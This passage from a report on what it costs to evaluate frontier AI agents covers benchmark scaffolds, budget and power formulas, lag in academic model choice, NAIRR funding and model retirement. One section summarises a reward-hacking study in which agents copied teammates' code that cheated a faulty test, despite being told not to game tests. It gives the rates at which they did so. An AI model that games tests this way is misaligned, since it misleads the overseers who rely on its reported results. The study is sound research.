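Huang's standard is agreement with the full benchmark, but the full benchmark cannot always separate two agents. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. Only the other 164 tasks could affect their order. Dropping the 336 tasks with identical results would save money without losing any information about how these ten compare, but it would not make the remaining differences clearer. Among the top 30 entries, no neighbouring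 pair differed by more than chance could explain.

### Extrapolating a score

The claim that a cheap model is a good stand-in for an expensive one can mean that its score predicts the expensive model's score, that a ranking obtained with it also holds for the expensive model, or that a method that helps it will also help the expensive model. The evidence is different for each of these meanings.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tried to predict the scores of future models from those of older ones. They fitted a straight line between release date and Elo rating, which comes from people's votes on pairs of replies. They then fitted an S-shaped curve between Elo rating and benchmark score. In tests on past question-and-answer results, the method was typically off by 9.5 points for the best models.

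They forecast that in January 2026 models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified in a simple scaffold (the "low-elicitation" forecast) and 87% in the best published scaffolds (the "high-elicitation" forecast). The forecasts were far apart because scaffolds made a large difference at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the team's simple scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one.

Both forecasts missed, in opposite directions. Guo and colleagues list Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, at 74.2% in mini-SWE-agent, 20 points above the low forecast. Among the leaderboard entries that Liu and colleagues analysed, all from 2025 or earlier, the best score was 79.2%, about 8 points below the high forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method ignored models trained to reason at length, which may explain why the low forecast was so far off. The low forecast also had models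 reaching 90% in a simple scaffold in January 2028, but Vals AI had measured 97% in mini-SWE-agent by September 2026.

The gap in scores between simple and elaborate scaffolds nearly closed with newer models. Guo and colleagues list Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in its developer's scaffold, a gap of 11 points. The gap for Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points. A researcher who measured a scaffold's benefit on an older model would therefore have greatly overestimated it for a newer one on this benchmark.

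Predicting a current model's score is easier than predicting a future one's. In *PACE*, Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026) predicted agent scores from 100 ordinary test questions. Getting equally good estimates from a sample of agent tasks would cost about 100 times as much. They predicted the scores of each of 14 models using data from the other 13. Across four agent benchmarks, the average error was 3.8 points, and the method ranked 84% of model pairs correctly.

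Its result on SWE-bench Verified is less impressive than it looks. The average error was only 2.1 points, but the method ordered only 79% of pairs of models correctly, which suggests that many of the models had similar scores. Of the 100 questions it selected for this benchmark, 65 tested visual understanding, although the bugs are described in text. These questions evidently help predict scores because strong models tend to be good at both visual understanding and fixing bugs, so the prediction could be wrong for a new model with an unusual mix of skills. The method also can't measure the effect of a scaffold, since all the agent scores came from the same one.

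### Which rankings carry over

A ranking of models usually carries over from one scaffold to another. Bulut analysed the part of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard where several models had run in several of the same scaffolds. Differences between models accounted for 81% of the variation in ability, differences between scaffolds for 14%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 5%. There were only 35 runs, so the models' share could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 93%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with 98 comparable runs, the models' share was 91%.

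When two models were run in the same two SWE-bench scaffolds, their order reversed in only 2 of 15 comparisons, both with small gaps between the models. Rankings were much less stable on GAIA, where Gundlach and colleagues found that only about 58% of pairs kept their order. This may be because the two GAIA scaffolds differed more or because the models were closer in performance. On coding tasks, at least, a cheap, simple scaffold is a reasonable way to rank models.

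A ranking of scaffolds carries over less well from one model to another. In Bulut's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best in the coding agent built by the company EPAM, where it solved 53% of the tasks. GPT-4o solved 26% in that scaffold, but 38% to 39% in two others. Liu and colleagues tested nine such combinations and found that in six of them, the benefit of one scaffold over another depended on the model. Some of these differences may come from changes to the scaffolds. EPAM submitted its agent three times with the same Claude model, and the agent solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks.

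Newer models give similar but weaker evidence. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports three open-weight models in the same three scaffolds:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Pi was the best scaffold for GLM-5.3 and the worst for the other two models, though its lead with GLM-5.3 was only about six of 642 tasks and could be chance. The models differed more clearly in how much the scaffold mattered. Changing it moved the score by 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest model, and by less than 2 points for the others. A pilot with Inkling would have shown a real effect that hardly matters for the stronger models.

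A larger model can also gain more than a smaller one from the same change, as Opus did with a planning scaffold on Starace's harder questions, where it gained more than Haiku. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), adding worked examples to the prompt gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 its joint-best result and Claude Haiku 4.5 its second-worst, but the test had only 15 tasks, too few to rule out chance.

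### Methods that help one model and hurt another

The most direct tests tune a scaffold automatically for one model and then run it unchanged with another. *Reinforcement Building* (2026) did this for software security tasks, *VERSE* (2026) for bug fixing, and *AutoSaddler* (2026) for GAIA2, a benchmark for general assistants. *HarnessCompass* (2026) and *MemoHarness* (2026) ran similar tests, the latter on Terminal-Bench. The last column shows the change from each model's original scaffold:

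| Study | Tuned for | Run with | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | GPT-OSS-120B | −12.2 |
| *Reinforcement Building* | Muse-Glimmer-30B | Gemma-4-31B | +24.5 |
| *VERSE* | A small model | Qwen3-Coder-480B and DeepSeek V3.2 | About 0 on average |
| *AutoSaddler* | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | +0.2 to +5.6 |
| *HarnessCompass* | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +3.8 |
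| *MemoHarness* | GPT-5.3-Codex | Six other models | +3.8 to +23.3 |

The same scaffold hurt GPT-OSS-120B but greatly helped Gemma-4-31B. *Reinforcement Building* attributes Gemma's gain to general repair procedures that the weaker model lacked. But Gemma gained more (32.2 points) from a scaffold tuned for Gemma.

The *VERSE* results are the most relevant to a researcher with a small budget, because they cover transfer from a small model to larger ones. Ten scaffolds tuned for the small model gave the larger models almost no benefit on average, but some did carry over. The paper compared rollouts and concluded that fixes for mistakes common to many models, such as badly quoted shell commands, still helped, while fixes for the small model's own habits did not.

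*MemoHarness* is the best counterexample, since all six new models improved. But its test set had only 18 tasks, so the average gain of 9.8 points amounts to fewer than two tasks. *HarnessCompass* also found a gain when moving between two strong models, but it was modest. So a method can carry over to other models, but a result on one cheap model isn't good evidence that it will.

Even when a method helps both models, testing it on the cheap one may overstate the benefit. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had strong models write scaffolds for weaker models answering questions about what characters in a story know and believe. The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4 mini's accuracy from 49% to 91%, largely by moving the reasoning into ordinary code. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started out stronger, gained less. These were single questions rather than agent tasks, but the same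 could happen with any method that fixes mistakes a stronger model rarely makes. Testing on a cheap model can also make a useful method look harmful. GPT-5 nano did far worse when it had to make its own tools, so researchers who tested only that model would have rejected a method that may help larger ones.

### Switching models during a rollout

Another way to save is to let a cheap model take some of an expensive model's turns. SWE-bench's maintainers tested this by changing mini-SWE-agent so that it picked one of two models at random on every turn. They ran several combinations on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified:

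| Models | Solved together | Solved separately |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 39 | 32 and 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 | 32 and 29 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 | 32 and 32 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 | 32 and 16 |

GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 did better together than either did alone, at about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between their individual costs. In a similar experiment on all 500 tasks, the models took alternate turns and solved 333, compared with 325 (65.0%) for GPT-5 alone. A difference of eight tasks could easily be chance.

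Mixing a strong model with a much weaker one was not a worthwhile way to save money. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano solved 20 of the 50 tasks when they shared each rollout, but would have solved about 24 if each had done half of the tasks alone. Mixed rollouts are also of little use for studying how a frontier model behaves, because a failure may come from either model or from one model's difficulty in continuing the other's work.

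### Reusing other people's rollouts

The cheapest option is to reuse existing rollouts. Kapoor and colleagues published HAL's logs, which contain about 2.5 billion tokens of model calls and record behavior that scores don't measure. For instance, Hugging Face reports that agents broke explicit instructions in their final answers on more than 60% of the tasks they failed. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, they almost never finished a run without a failed tool call. Anyone can look for other patterns in the same logs without rerunning the agents, though having a language model read billions of tokens also costs money.

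Even results without logs can answer some questions. Ndzomga, Huang, Bulut, and Liu and colleagues all worked from existing results. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, used such records to predict how a model would do in a scaffold it had never run in. They gave each model an ability *m*, each scaffold an ability *s* and each task a difficulty *d*, and set the chance of success at

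1/(1 + *e*^−(*m* + *s* − *d*)).

If *m* + *s* equals *d*, the agent has an even chance of succeeding. The records give *m* from the model's runs in other scaffolds and *s* from the scaffold's runs with other models.

Bulut fitted a similar formula with an extra term for each pairing. For a new pairing of a known model and a known scaffold, the predicted score was off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Averaging the model's other runs was about as good, with errors of 7.2 and 4.9 points. When the model or the scaffold was new, the error rose to about 11 points. An average run on SWE-bench Verified costs $350 to $500, according to Ge and colleagues, so a free estimate can help decide what to test. It can't replace the test if the expected difference is only a few points.

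Poor record-keeping limits what researchers can learn from public results. Liu and colleagues found that only 46% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard listed a single model in a usable form, and some entries used different names for the same model. Bulut found two entries whose task-by-task results contradicted their reported scores. One had a reported score of 69.6%, but every task was marked as failed. Including these two entries in the analysis would have made the effect of particular pairings look more than five times as large.

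Every Eval Ever, a project of the EvalEval Coalition, is meant to reduce such problems. It provides a common format for results, programs that check the files, and converters from popular testing software such as Inspect AI. By April 2026, dozens of contributors had added results to its public collection. The format can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as which version of a scaffold produced an old result.

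Some questions need fresh rollouts however good the records are. Old logs can't show how an agent would have acted with a different instruction, or how a newly released model behaves. They are also weak evidence about causes, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together, and a scaffold may look good because a skilled team tuned it for one model. Most of HAL's results come from single runs, which can't show how reliably an agent succeeds.

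### An experiment for about $1,200

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether checking an agent's tool calls before they run helps Claude Fable 5.2 fix bugs, and has three versions of the checker. The example rollout in the previous section cost $2.34 with Fable 5.2 and caching. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's tokens cost about 15 cents per run in RECLAIM, so assume that price for two cheap models. The researcher could proceed as follows:

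1. **Look for the problem ($47).** Run Fable 5.2 on 20 tasks in the ordinary scaffold and read the failures. If bad tool calls hardly ever cause them, the checker has little to fix, and the experiment can stop here.
2. **Run a pilot ($120).** Test the ordinary scaffold and all three versions on 100 tasks with both cheap models, 800 rollouts in all. The tasks should be ones that these models sometimes solve. The pilot is mainly for finding bugs in the checker and faults in the tasks. The version to take forward is one that works with both models and fixes mistakes that Fable 5.2 also made.
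3. **Confirm the result ($936).** Run Fable 5.2 with and without that version on 100 different tasks, twice each, for 400 rollouts. Recent public results can identify tasks that strong agents solve 30% to 70% of the time. The researcher should fix the tasks, settings and analysis beforehand.

The total is $1,103, or about $1,210 if a tenth of the rollouts have to be run a second time.

When success rates are near one half, an experiment with *m* rollouts per scaffold has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2/√*m* at the usual 5% significance level. The confirmation has 200 rollouts per scaffold, so it can reliably detect a difference of about 14 points. If half of the benchmark's tasks are of medium difficulty and the checker doesn't affect the others, that equals 7 points on the whole benchmark. Running all four scaffolds twice on 500 tasks with Fable 5.2 would detect a difference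 of about 4.5 points but would cost $9,360 before any repeats.

The analysis should compare the two scaffolds task by task. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) compares a new scaffold, SPELL, with mini-SWE-agent this way, using GPT-5.4 for both. On Terminal-Bench, nine tasks were solved only in mini-SWE-agent and one only in SPELL. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, 13 were solved only in mini-SWE-agent and 16 only in SPELL, which is no evidence of a difference. The SWE-bench Lite comparison cost about $190. With two runs per task, the researcher can compare the share of successes on each task, so one lucky rollout counts for less.

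If Fable 5.2 does no better with the checker, the researcher can't conclude that the checker is useless, since the experiment could easily miss a gain of 5 points on these tasks. If Fable 5.2 does better, the result applies to that model, even if the cheap models showed a larger gain. Either way, Fable 5.2's success rate on the selected tasks isn't comparable with scores on the full benchmark.

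## Who can afford to study frontier agents?

Many research groups and some individuals could pay for a $1,200 experiment. But published agent experiments cost anywhere from $18 to millions of dollars, and what a researcher can find out depends heavily on their budget.

### What different researchers have spent

Starace, who compared three scaffolds on GAIA, is an independent researcher. On the harder questions, Starace reports costs of $0.52 to $1.20 per correct answer with the Claude models and $0.23 to $0.51 with the others. The Claude models gave 1,191 correct answers and the others 1,205, so the total for those questions was roughly $900 to $2,000, excluding pilot runs. Salunkhe and colleagues, a university group, spent $4,835 on RECLAIM, and Kapoor and colleagues, a much larger collaboration, spent about $40,000 on HAL.

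According to the Hugging Face article, one GAIA run with a frontier model, at up to $2,829, can cost more than a doctoral student's annual travel budget, though the article gives no figure for that budget. It also reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a public body, ran agents for millions of steps to study the effect of extra computation, but it doesn't give the cost. In the earlier example of a 50-step rollout with Claude Fable 5.2, each step cost about 4.7 cents with caching. At that rate, a million steps would cost about $47,000.

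Universities fell behind companies in computing power before agents became common. Hugging Face cites a 2023 article in *Science* by Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, who found that industry's models in 2021 were 29 times larger than academic ones. They also found that about 70% of people with new AI doctorates went into industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. At that time, training a model was the main expense, and testing one looked cheap by comparison. Today, a group that can afford to retrain a small model may not be able to afford the benchmarks that other researchers expect it to report.

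### What a larger budget can detect

Suppose a researcher splits a budget of *B* dollars evenly between two scaffolds, and each rollout costs *c* dollars. Each scaffold then gets *m* = *B*/(2*c*) rollouts. With success rates near one half, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 2/√*m*, as in the previous section. Calling that difference δ and solving for the budget gives

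*B* = 8*c*/δ².

Detecting a difference half as large therefore costs four times as much. The table uses two prices from earlier examples, $2.34 for a 50-step rollout with Fable 5.2 and caching, and $100 for a model near its limit on a task that takes a person 20 hours.

| Difference to detect | Budget at $2.34 per rollout | Budget at $100 per rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | $470 | $20,000 |
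| 10 points | $1,900 | $80,000 |
| 5 points | $7,500 | $320,000 |
| 2 points | $47,000 | $2,000,000 |

An individual could find a large effect on short tasks for a few hundred dollars. Finding a 5-point effect on the long tasks would cost eight times as much as the whole of HAL. These figures are rough, because comparing scaffolds task by task can lower the cost, and repeating the same few tasks gives less information than the formula assumes.

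### The studies that become unaffordable first

Skipping repeated runs is an obvious way to save money, since a single run produces a score. PaperBench, the paper-replication benchmark, costs about $9,500 per run. Eight runs of one agent would cost more than $75,000, and running six models three times each would cost more than $150,000. According to Hugging Face, HAL's team had stopped testing new models by April 2026 to concentrate on reliability.

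OpenAI made a cheaper version of PaperBench, called Code-Dev, because many groups can't pay for the full one. Code-Dev grades the agent's code without running it, which lowers the cost to about $4,200. It therefore leaves out much of what makes replication hard, since code can look right and still fail to reproduce a result.

Repeating an experiment is more expensive in research on self-improving agents, because each repeat is a full search in which the researcher runs every candidate scaffold from every round on a set of tasks. A search with ten rounds, five candidates per round and 50 tasks takes 2,500 rollouts, or $5,850 at $2.34 each. That search is only one data point, because a second might find different improvements or none. Zelikman and colleagues ran their search 25 times with GPT-3.5, and 25 searches at $5,850 each would cost about $146,000.

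Large teams of agents can cost even more, but the number of agents is a poor predictor of the total cost, as two projects from late 2026 show.

### Ten thousand agents at OpenAI, twenty thousand at a business school

In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes about 10,000 agents working in parallel, which reached the solution 88 hours after the first agents started. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about 13 million per agent.

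OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison calculated that the 300 billion output tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it attempted would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at the same price. OpenAI used its own computers and an unreleased model, so its real costs may have been quite different.

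Two months later, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reported experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid is the only author, and Harvard Business School paid for the research. The experiments tested whether agents copy one another's cheating. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test, which correct code would always fail, and was told not to game the tests. Many of the agents could also read code their teammates had submitted. In one experiment with such teams, 94% of the agents that saw cheating code that had been accepted also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

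Vaid's agents did far less work than OpenAI's. Each was one session with a model, limited to 20 tool calls, and an agent that took part in several rounds counted once per round. The largest networks had 256 members, but 65 of those were scripted (one always cheated and 64 always submitted honest code), so at most 191 live agents worked in any one network.

Vaid doesn't report the cost. As a rough estimate, if every session started with 3,000 tokens and took 20 steps that each added 1,000, the model would process 250,000 input tokens per session and about 5 billion in total. That would cost about $10,000 at Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $2 per million input tokens, not counting output or any discount for repeated text. The actual cost depends on the prices of the models Vaid used, but it was probably hundreds of times smaller than OpenAI's.

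About four fifths of the sessions used GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest model in its family. Vaid doesn't attribute this choice to cost, but the results show the risk of relying on a cheap model. A single accepted cheat raised the share of agents that cheated from 44% to 96% with Luna and from 17% to 58% with the medium-sized Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Size may not explain the difference, since Opus comes from another company and was trained differently. Without the tests on other models, readers could easily have assumed the result applied to every frontier model.

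OpenAI's project also had a smaller success, in which nearly 100 agents worked for about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. If each agent wrote tokens at the same hourly rate as those in the larger group, they produced about 740 million, which would cost $37,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The true figures could be higher, because OpenAI added agents to the larger group over time, so the hourly rate per agent is probably an underestimate. A well-funded university group might be able to pay that much, but no outsider could have bought access to the unreleased model.

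Outside mathematicians were working on closely related problems at the time. Axios points out that a company selling research tools to scientists can also far outspend them on the same question.

### Which models outside researchers test

If researchers can't afford the best models, their papers should tend to test weaker ones. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) measured how far the models in academic papers are behind the frontier. They searched a large catalogue of research for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that tested named language models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. Their study covers language models in general, so it is only indirect evidence about research on agents.

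To compare models, the audit uses Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. GPT-5 is set at 150 on this scale, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, scores 142.0, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 149.9. Models of the same tier but one major generation apart differ by about 12 points on average.

For each paper, Gringras and Salahshoor generally subtracted the score of the highest-scoring model the paper tested from that of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median gap was 10.45 points, or a little less than a generation. About 17% of papers had no gap, because they tested the best model. The gap grew by 4.07 points with each later year of publication.

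The gap depends heavily on when the tests took place, and most papers don't give a date. Where the date was missing, the audit assumed the tests ran 180 days before publication. If it had assumed no delay, the median gap would be 14.84 points, and if it had assumed a year, 3.83. Among the 746 papers that state a test date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

This smaller figure requires no guess about test dates, but the papers that gave those dates may not be typical. Only 5% of programming papers gave one, compared with 28% of medical papers. Still, 3.52 is close to the result for a one-year delay, which suggests that many researchers run their tests more than six months before publication. In that case, 10.45 is too high. The direction of the trend is more certain than the size of the gap, because the gap widened under every delay used in the audit.

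Vague descriptions of models also affect the result. Many papers identify their model only as "ChatGPT", which the audit treats as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead inferred the likely version from the date, the median gap fell to 9.01 points.

A researcher can fall behind the frontier by testing an old model, which the audit calls temporal lag, or by testing a weaker model from a recent release, which it calls tier lag. A paper has tier lag if a better model from the same family was available at the time of the test and came out within 90 days of the tested one. For example, a paper that tested GPT-4o mini when GPT-4o was available has tier lag. The rest of a paper's gap to the frontier is temporal lag.

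Among the 4,014 papers with tier lag, the median lag was 12.63 points. This figure is sensitive to the release date used for GPT-4, because 2,588 of the papers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo when GPT-4 was available, and the audit dates the two models exactly 90 days apart. OpenAI's own release date for GPT-4 is a day earlier, which puts the pair outside the 90-day limit and lowers the median to 8.54. The audit also excludes papers with no better sibling model to compare, so tier lag on this index is positive by definition. On an index from Artificial Analysis, the median is zero.

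None of this shows that cost is the cause. Gringras and Salahshoor mention expensive API access as one possible reason for the widening gap, alongside slow publication and incomplete reporting, but they didn't test any of these explanations. Lack of money could easily explain tier lag, since the weaker model in a release is usually cheaper. It explains temporal lag less convincingly. In early 2026, the best model in a paper was most often GPT-4o, followed by GPT-4, but the price of a given level of ability had fallen so fast that a researcher short of money could probably have found a newer model that was both better and cheaper. Habit, slow publication or free access to an old model may explain such choices better.

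### Studies that researchers changed to save money

Some researchers provide more direct evidence by describing what they gave up. Starace turned off extended reasoning after pilot runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between providers. Even so, the prepaid credit for Claude ran out twice, and Anthropic's service rejected 1,446 attempts before they started. Starace added credit and reran them, so running out did not itself leave gaps in the results, but it did mean that Claude's other failed attempts got fewer retries than those of Gemini and GPT-5.5. Turning off reasoning was a more serious loss, because many people now use these models with it on.

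Cost also affected the *Frontier Lag* audit itself. Gringras and Salahshoor had planned to use GPT-5.4 mini to read the papers, but they switched to DeepSeek V4 Flash, partly because it cost about 7% as much per token. The lower price made a larger study possible. They also lacked the resources to have people classify all 18,574 papers, so they checked samples of the model's work, which gave some protection against its mistakes.

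Other teams left out expensive models. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded Claude, GPT and Gemini from RECLAIM, and Kapoor and colleagues skipped a $20,000 run of Claude Opus 4.1. These were among the models readers would most want to know about.

These examples show that cost changes some studies, but not how often. Researchers who abandon an idea because it is too expensive rarely publish a paper about it, so published work probably understates the problem.

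### What $18 can buy

There is also a good case that small groups can now do more than ever. In August 2025, SWE-bench's maintainers ran GPT-5 mini on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in about an hour and a half for $18, or 3.6 cents per task. They published the command so that anyone with an API account could repeat the run without a GPU.

HELM, a large collection of mostly question-and-answer tests from 2022, cost up to $10,926 in API fees for a single model. Testing an open-weight model on it took between 540 and 4,200 GPU-hours, according to Hugging Face. An $18 agent run is much cheaper than most of those tests, even though the agent takes many steps for each task.

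At this price, even repeated runs are affordable. Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a 2-point gain on SWE-bench Verified takes about nine runs. Running two scaffolds nine times each with GPT-5 mini would cost $324. A doctoral student could therefore compare scaffolds more carefully than many published studies do, but only for a cheap model on bug fixes of this kind.

Starace's and Vaid's studies also support this view. One researcher completed 5,907 attempts with five models from three companies, and the other ran 17 preregistered experiments. Vaid ran the two small open-weight models on a single GPU. Neither researcher had to build or maintain a cluster to use the closed models.

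The $18 example is limited because it used a small model, which cost less than a fifth as much to run as GPT-5, on a benchmark that is now too easy for the best models. Answering new questions about frontier agents usually requires harder tasks and more expensive models, so falling prices mostly help small groups study abilities that were at the frontier a year ago.

A small group can still contribute a great deal by looking for large effects in short tasks, which is a much better use of a small budget than trying to rank the best agents. By the formula above, detecting an effect of 50 points takes about 16 rollouts per condition, while detecting one of 5 points takes 1,600. Vaid's tasks were short, and the effect was so large that a few dozen agents per condition would have revealed it.

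### Public computing and API credits

The largest public remedy in the United States is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, data and other tools. The National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, started it in January 2024 with partners including NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI. The programme was due to end in January 2026 but is becoming permanent, according to GovExec (2026).

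NAIRR's pilot phase supported more than 700 projects in two years, according to TechNews' *美國國家科學基金會 NAIRR 計畫重塑科學研究成果豐碩，輝達贊助 AI 基礎設施居功厥偉* (2026). The projects ranged from predicting proteins to monitoring epidemics, so research on agents competes with many other fields. NVIDIA's contribution gives a researcher at least four of its DGX servers for at least a month. With eight GPUs per server, that is about 23,000 GPU-hours, worth $46,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. If the servers have H100s, four servers could also hold Kimi K3.1 Pro at four bits per parameter, which needs 24 GPUs.

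In September 2026, NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run a NAIRR operations centre (Bruch, 2026). NSF says the centre will run the national portal and bring together computing, data and models from different providers. The award works out at $7 million a year, which would pay for 175 experiments the size of HAL. However, the grant covers operations and coordination and excludes direct research and infrastructure purchases, according to GrantExec's listing, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*.

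*NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026) reports that a separate programme will fund regional hubs, starting with ten. If those ten shared the $100 million equally, each would get $10 million. NSF intends the hubs to give researchers, students and teachers more computing through partnerships with state and local governments. Like NAIRR, the hubs serve science in general.

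Researchers can use GPUs to train small agents and run open-weight models, but to study Claude or GPT they need money for an API or free credits from the company. With Fable 5.2, $1,000 in credits would pay for about 430 of the example rollouts, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points between two scaffolds. The same amount would pay for only about a third of one GAIA run, which costs $2,829. Small grants of credits can therefore support pilot studies and tests of large effects, but not a broad comparison of frontier agents.

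Gringras and Salahshoor propose that research funders explicitly pay for API access. They warn that without this support, only a few well-funded groups with close ties to industry may be able to test frontier models at scale, while other academics test older, free models. A funder could start by paying for the repeated runs and stronger models that researchers now cut, since adding them to an existing experiment takes little work. Giving each of 20 groups a budget the size of RECLAIM's would cost under $100,000 in total.

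Nobody yet knows how much this would narrow the gap. If slow publication causes most of it, API credits will make little difference, and if researchers use old models out of habit, they may spend the credits on those. Gringras and Salahshoor plan to repeat their audit in the second quarter of 2028. That would show whether the gap has changed, but not whether funding changed it. To find that out, researchers could, for example, compare similar groups with and without credits.

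## How does reliance on paid APIs affect who can check and extend results?

A researcher who reads about an agent result may want to rerun it, test it on another model, find out why it holds or build on it. A closed model's API is enough for some of these purposes but not for others:

| Purpose | Closed model through an API | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the experiment | Possible until the provider withdraws or changes the model | Possible as long as someone has the parameters and suitable hardware |
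| Test the claim on another model | Easy for anyone with an account | Easy for models that fit the hardware |
| Find out why it holds | The researcher can change the prompts, tools and history | The researcher can also examine the model's internal activity |
| Build on it | The researcher can write new scaffolds, but the provider controls training | The researcher can also retrain the model |

APIs are most useful for testing a claim on other models. Starace compared five models from three companies, and anyone with an API account could test a sixth.

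Rerunning an experiment is harder, because a rerun never repeats an agent's steps exactly. Salunkhe and colleagues point out that RECLAIM's rollouts depend on chance and on a live machine. A second run can therefore only show whether the success rate is about the same. Suppose an agent solves 52 of 100 tasks the first time and 45 the second. The standard error of the difference is √(0.25/100 + 0.25/100), or about 7 points, so a 7-point gap is no evidence against the original result. A convincing check requires many new rollouts with the original model, which must still be available.

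### Retired models

HAL should be one of the easiest agent experiments to repeat, since Kapoor and colleagues built it to run a whole benchmark from a single command. But its nine models are disappearing. The dates below come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, OpenAI's *Deprecations* and its November 2026 update, and Google's release notes:

| Model in HAL | Withdrawal date |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 19, 2026 |
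| Gemini 2.0 Flash | June 1, 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2026 |
| o4-mini | October 23, 2026 |
| GPT-5 and o3 | December 11, 2026 |
| GPT-4.1 | January 14, 2027 |
| DeepSeek V3 and DeepSeek R1 | None, because the parameters are public |

Four of the nine models had reached their withdrawal dates by December 5, 2026. By mid-January, only the two open-weight models will be left. The withdrawals also make gaps in the original study permanent. For instance, Kapoor and colleagues skipped a Claude Opus 4.1 run because of its cost, and a group with more money can no longer do that run through Anthropic's API.

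Outside researchers will also lose the ability to rerun other results. The comparison of GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano on MCPMark is some of the clearest evidence on how agents perform with smaller models of the same family, and OpenAI will shut down all three models on December 11. The command that SWE-bench's maintainers published for running GPT-5 mini on 500 bugs for $18 will stop working the same day.

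Researchers can sometimes keep using a model after its developer withdraws it. Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud service set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they sell, so a model may stay available there for longer. OpenAI may sell a customer dedicated capacity to keep using an old model, but researchers have to ask its sales team. Other platforms can also retire a model earlier than its developer does. According to an answer on the Microsoft Learn forum, standard deployments of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Microsoft's cloud ended on March 31, 2026, nine and a half months before OpenAI's own retirement date.

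Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice for most models and three months' for specialised versions, but can withdraw a preview model with about two weeks' notice. Peer review often takes longer than 60 days, so a model can be retired while a paper about it is still under review.

*Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) measured how often biomedical papers use models that providers retire. The study searched the abstracts of papers published since 2022 and found 5,242 that used at least one of the 50 most common models, with 8,931 mentions in all. About 42% of the mentions involved a model that the provider had withdrawn before publication or would withdraw within two years of it. Of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 came out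 after Anthropic had retired it.

The 42% figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues collected the dates, OpenAI had not announced one for GPT-4o, which accounted for 1,318 mentions. OpenAI has since set the date as January 14, 2027. If all those papers appeared within two years of that date, the share would rise to 56%, though some probably appeared earlier. Most of these papers are not about agents, but they depend on the same APIs.

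Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to them for ongoing and comparative studies. It has committed to keeping the parameters of retired models and hopes to make old models publicly available again at some point. Until then, only Anthropic could in principle rerun an old experiment on a retired Claude model.

### Code that depends on a retired model

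Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, matched 3,933 code changes on GitHub to model retirements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After correcting for false matches, Kim estimates that developers made 82% of the switches to another model after the shutdown date. In 94% of cases, they had to edit the source code because they had written the model's name into it.

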